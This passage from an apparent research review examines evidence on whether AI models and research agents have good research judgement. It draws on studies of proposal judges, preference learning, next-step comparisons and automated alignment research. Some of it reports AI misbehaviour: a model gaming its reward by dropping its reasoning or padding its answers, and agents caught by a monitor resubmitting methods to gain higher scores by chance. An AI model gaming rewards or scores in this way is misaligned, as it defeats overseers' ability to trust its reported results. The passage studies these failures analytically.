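The commercial models answered the same question the judge was trained on, with the same wording, so they may share its weaknesses, such as a bias toward ambitious claims. The judge learned from abstracts of completed research, but the second model only has to write an abstract that resembles one. It can promise a general method that solves a well-known problem without any experiment to contradict it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. Their evaluation shows that the model learned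 to write proposals that other models predict will be cited, but not that its ideas are good.

Mule and colleagues saw a more obvious case of a model exploiting its reward. They gave it points for a correct prediction and for using the required format, hoping it would reason before answering. Late in training, it stopped reasoning and wrote only the nine tokens needed to earn the reward. When they penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Another version gave superficial reasons, such as that one method was "more recent". By the end of training, these models still chose the right method for 71% to 73% of the pairs, so their final accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

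### Fifteen comparisons from one researcher

One of the 2026 studies, *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues), tests learning from very little feedback. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms chose between pairs of research proposals. The system learned from 15 of each person's choices and was then tested on predicting another ten.

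A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and importance. The system then computes

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆,

where each *x* is the difference between the two proposals on one criterion and each *w* is the weight a researcher gives it. If *U* is positive, the system predicts that she will choose the first proposal. Suppose the first is two points better on novelty and the second is two points better on generality. A researcher with weights of 1 for novelty and 0.5 for generality has a *U* of 1 and picks the first. Someone with the weights reversed has a *U* of −1 and picks the second. The system can also learn rules for cases that fixed weights miss.

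Fan and colleagues first fitted general weights and rules to the verdicts of three AI models that could see how each line of research had later turned out. They then used the 15 choices to adjust these weights and rules to the individual researcher. In the table, a prediction counts only if it is right in both orders of the pair, and pairs the researcher felt sure about count for more.

| What the system used | Score |
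|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| General weights and rules only | 0.680 |
| The 15 choices, starting from random weights | 0.670 |
| General weights and rules, adjusted by the 15 choices | 0.693 |

The 15 choices raised the score by 0.013 over the general weights and rules alone, or about one pair out of 70. With a smaller language model, they raised it by 0.075, or about five pairs. The study is too small to distinguish either gain from luck. The system learned almost as well from the choices when it started from random weights, but it still had the six criteria, so it only had to find a few numbers. GPT-5.5 did much worse with the same 15 choices and no such structure, as we would expect from learning theory.

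Two of the researchers disagreed on five of the ten pairs, so no single ranking from pooled data can match both of them. Adjusting to one of them raised correct predictions from four to eight, but adjusting to the other lowered them from seven to six.

The 15 choices record which proposals a researcher liked, not how the projects turned out, and she may have been wrong every time. Each choice is also immediate feedback on one decision, so the study is closer to mentoring than to learning from finished projects. To test learning from sparse outcomes, Fan and colleagues could replace the choices with the results of 15 completed pairs of projects and check whether the system gets better at predicting the next ten.

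### Whether pooled records can stand in for experience

For some judgements, pooled records can probably replace what an individual researcher learns from her own projects. She can learn very little from thirty noisy outcomes about which topics attract citations or which kinds of method tend to win on a benchmark, and the trained models predict both fairly well. Despite their long careers, the editors in management research placed fewer pitches correctly than a model trained on 4,479 examples. For this purpose, at least, a developer who has these records doesn't need a model that learns from a few dozen outcomes.

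Pooled records cover only part of research taste, though. The three large datasets have the same publication bias as the papers they come from, so a model trained on them learns little about which ideas aren't worth finishing. The records also leave out decisions made within a project, such as whether to spend two weeks on an odd result. They are useful partly because researchers with taste chose which projects to start and which to write up. A model that proposes its own ideas will produce many that no researcher would have tried, and its training gives it little basis for rejecting them.

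The results also leave open whether a machine with a rich prior could learn to judge research from only a few outcomes, as people supposedly do. The models had such a prior, but they were trained on thousands of labels. Where a study measured how well the model ranked pairs of papers or pitches before that training, its ability was already substantial, which is evidence that the prior matters.

Carrying out the ideas would better test what the judges have learned. Researchers could take pairs of new proposals, record which one the judge picks, and then complete both without knowing its pick. They would need about 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' study took roughly 100 hours each. At that rate, the test would take 38,800 hours, or nearly 20 years of work for one person. AI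 agents could do some of the work, if they can be trusted to test each idea fairly.

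## What research agents now in use show about judgement

AI companies already use agents to help with their own research. If these agents show good judgement, current training methods can supply at least some of the prior that human researchers bring to their first projects. In tests published in 2026, agents did well when they could quickly check an idea against a fixed score, but much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether the evidence was good enough.

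### The next step in a research session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares the company's models with its own researchers. Between January and March, the researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher pursued a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether that step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

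Choosing moments when the researcher went wrong favours the model. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and the quality of each one's suggestions varies from moment to moment independently of the other's. Over all moments, each would win half the time. If we kept only the moments when the researcher's suggestion was among the worse half of her suggestions, the model would win 75% of the time. If we kept only the better half, it would win 25% of the time.

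Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, detours would have to make up about two thirds of all decisions for the model to win half. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are, but the two results suggest that the researchers still had better judgement unless they went wrong very often.

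The 20% also shows that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever Claude wrote, though it might have had a milder bias. A harder problem is that the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour.

The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more convincing than either model's score, because both were tested on the same 129 moments. Mythos Preview won about 17 more. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of this size would differ by that much only about one time in 30.

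Most of these next steps were probably what Nanda calls tactical decisions, which researchers can check quickly. Anthropic reports that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals, and that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could teach models to choose problems well, but suggests that taste may be like explaining jokes, which models couldn't do at first but later learned. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence for this view, at least for small decisions.

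### Six days with an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently tested agents on whole projects. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

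Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, including repairing faulty servers, and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Both reviewers rejected the papers they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

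David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". The five traits looked hand-picked, and the training texts were small, with little to justify them. The main measure might also have been circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formal writing, and then counted how many words typical of that trait the models used. A model could do well just by copying the vocabulary.

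Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected mainly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although he knew from his own work that those signals don't work. He also thought the detector the agent recommended instead was largely a copy of earlier methods.

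Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned or narrowed those ideas too soon. The agent studying personality planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

The agents rejected these ideas after tests that were too small and weak to justify such quick decisions. Suppose an agent thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and its test would detect a real effect only 40% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when none exists. A negative result should lower the 50% to about 39%, which is too small a drop to justify giving up. If the test could detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same result would lower it to about 10%. By contrast, the biologists in Dunbar's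 recordings usually suspected the method before they doubted the theory.

The agents also failed to make good use of criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't start again, even though they had something like a value function indicating that the project was going badly. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper, because it never saw a good one.

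They repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best of them properly.

Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Nobody asked a person to answer either question in six days, so we don't know how a doctoral student would have done. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible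 bias. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

### Many trials in place of good ideas

Agents have done much better on problems where each attempt gets a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct faults in small language models, such as deception or caving to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again. Each team had up to 48 hours.

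For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each. The proposals covered seven of the ten faults in the study. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

This result doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The researchers submitted about four proposals per fault, against roughly 150 methods from the agents, and couldn't revise them after seeing a result. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win each comparison 97% of the time and all seven about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either, and they add that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the agents' best method look better than it is. In a separate test for deception, in which another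 model questioned the trained one over several turns, the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the agents' ranking.

The study shows how far many quick trials can make up for poor judgement. Suppose 20% of a researcher's ideas work, but only 2% of an agent's do. With one attempt each, the researcher is ten times as likely to succeed. With 150 attempts, the agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one idea that works. If each attempt takes months and there is time for only three, the researcher's chance of at least one success is 49% and the agent's is 6%.

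Chen and colleagues also tested whether a good starting idea helps. They ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving each agent in a team a different human proposal didn't help either. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

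The human proposals may have added little because the agents could already find similar ideas in the literature, so their small effect doesn't show that human ideas are worthless to agents. All the teams read a survey of earlier research before they started, and that research consists largely of human ideas. For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method shared the same core idea, training the model to give the same answers with and without pressure.

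An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), found that starting directions did matter. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

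The nine agents made faster progress and reached a higher score when each was assigned a different starting direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few approaches. This comparison involved only one team of each kind, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear why their results differ. The newer agents may need less guidance, or the survey of earlier research may have given them enough.

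A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful discovery. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the agents' best methods to a full-sized Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

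Before the agents started, people also did much of the work that requires taste. They decided which faults mattered, chose the benchmarks and checked that they measured the right thing. Chen and colleagues expect judgement to matter more for faults that appear only when a model works for days, because agents won't be able to try hundreds of methods. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, much like the models trained on the results of published papers.

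### How often people step in

Records of everyday use also suggest that agents still depend on people. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

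Because these figures leave out failed tasks, agents must have completed an even smaller share of all their attempts without help. But an intervention may have nothing to do with judgement, since a person might only supply a missing password. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

### Where the agents' judgement came from

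Agents can propose sensible first hypotheses and sometimes suggest a better next step than a researcher did. This is evidence that current methods can supply some of the necessary prior. But outsiders can't tell which part of the training supplied it, because developers don't publish what they train these systems on.

Mythos Preview may do better than Opus 4.5 because its pretraining covered more research. Its developers may also have used more reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where a program can check the result within minutes, or paid experts to judge individual decisions. The model could also have learned from records of research sessions like those in the test. The improvement would support the argument from human researchers only if it came from training on a small number of project-level outcomes, and no published result separates the effect of such training from the effects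 of other causes.

Researchers could test this by giving the saved versions of OLMo the same moments from real research sessions and seeing when in training the suggestions start to improve. They could then train one copy of a single version on a few dozen project outcomes, another on experts' verdicts about individual decisions, and a third on more research papers, and compare the copies on new sessions. Anthropic's sessions are private, but a university laboratory could record its own, including a random sample of decisions as well as those that went wrong.
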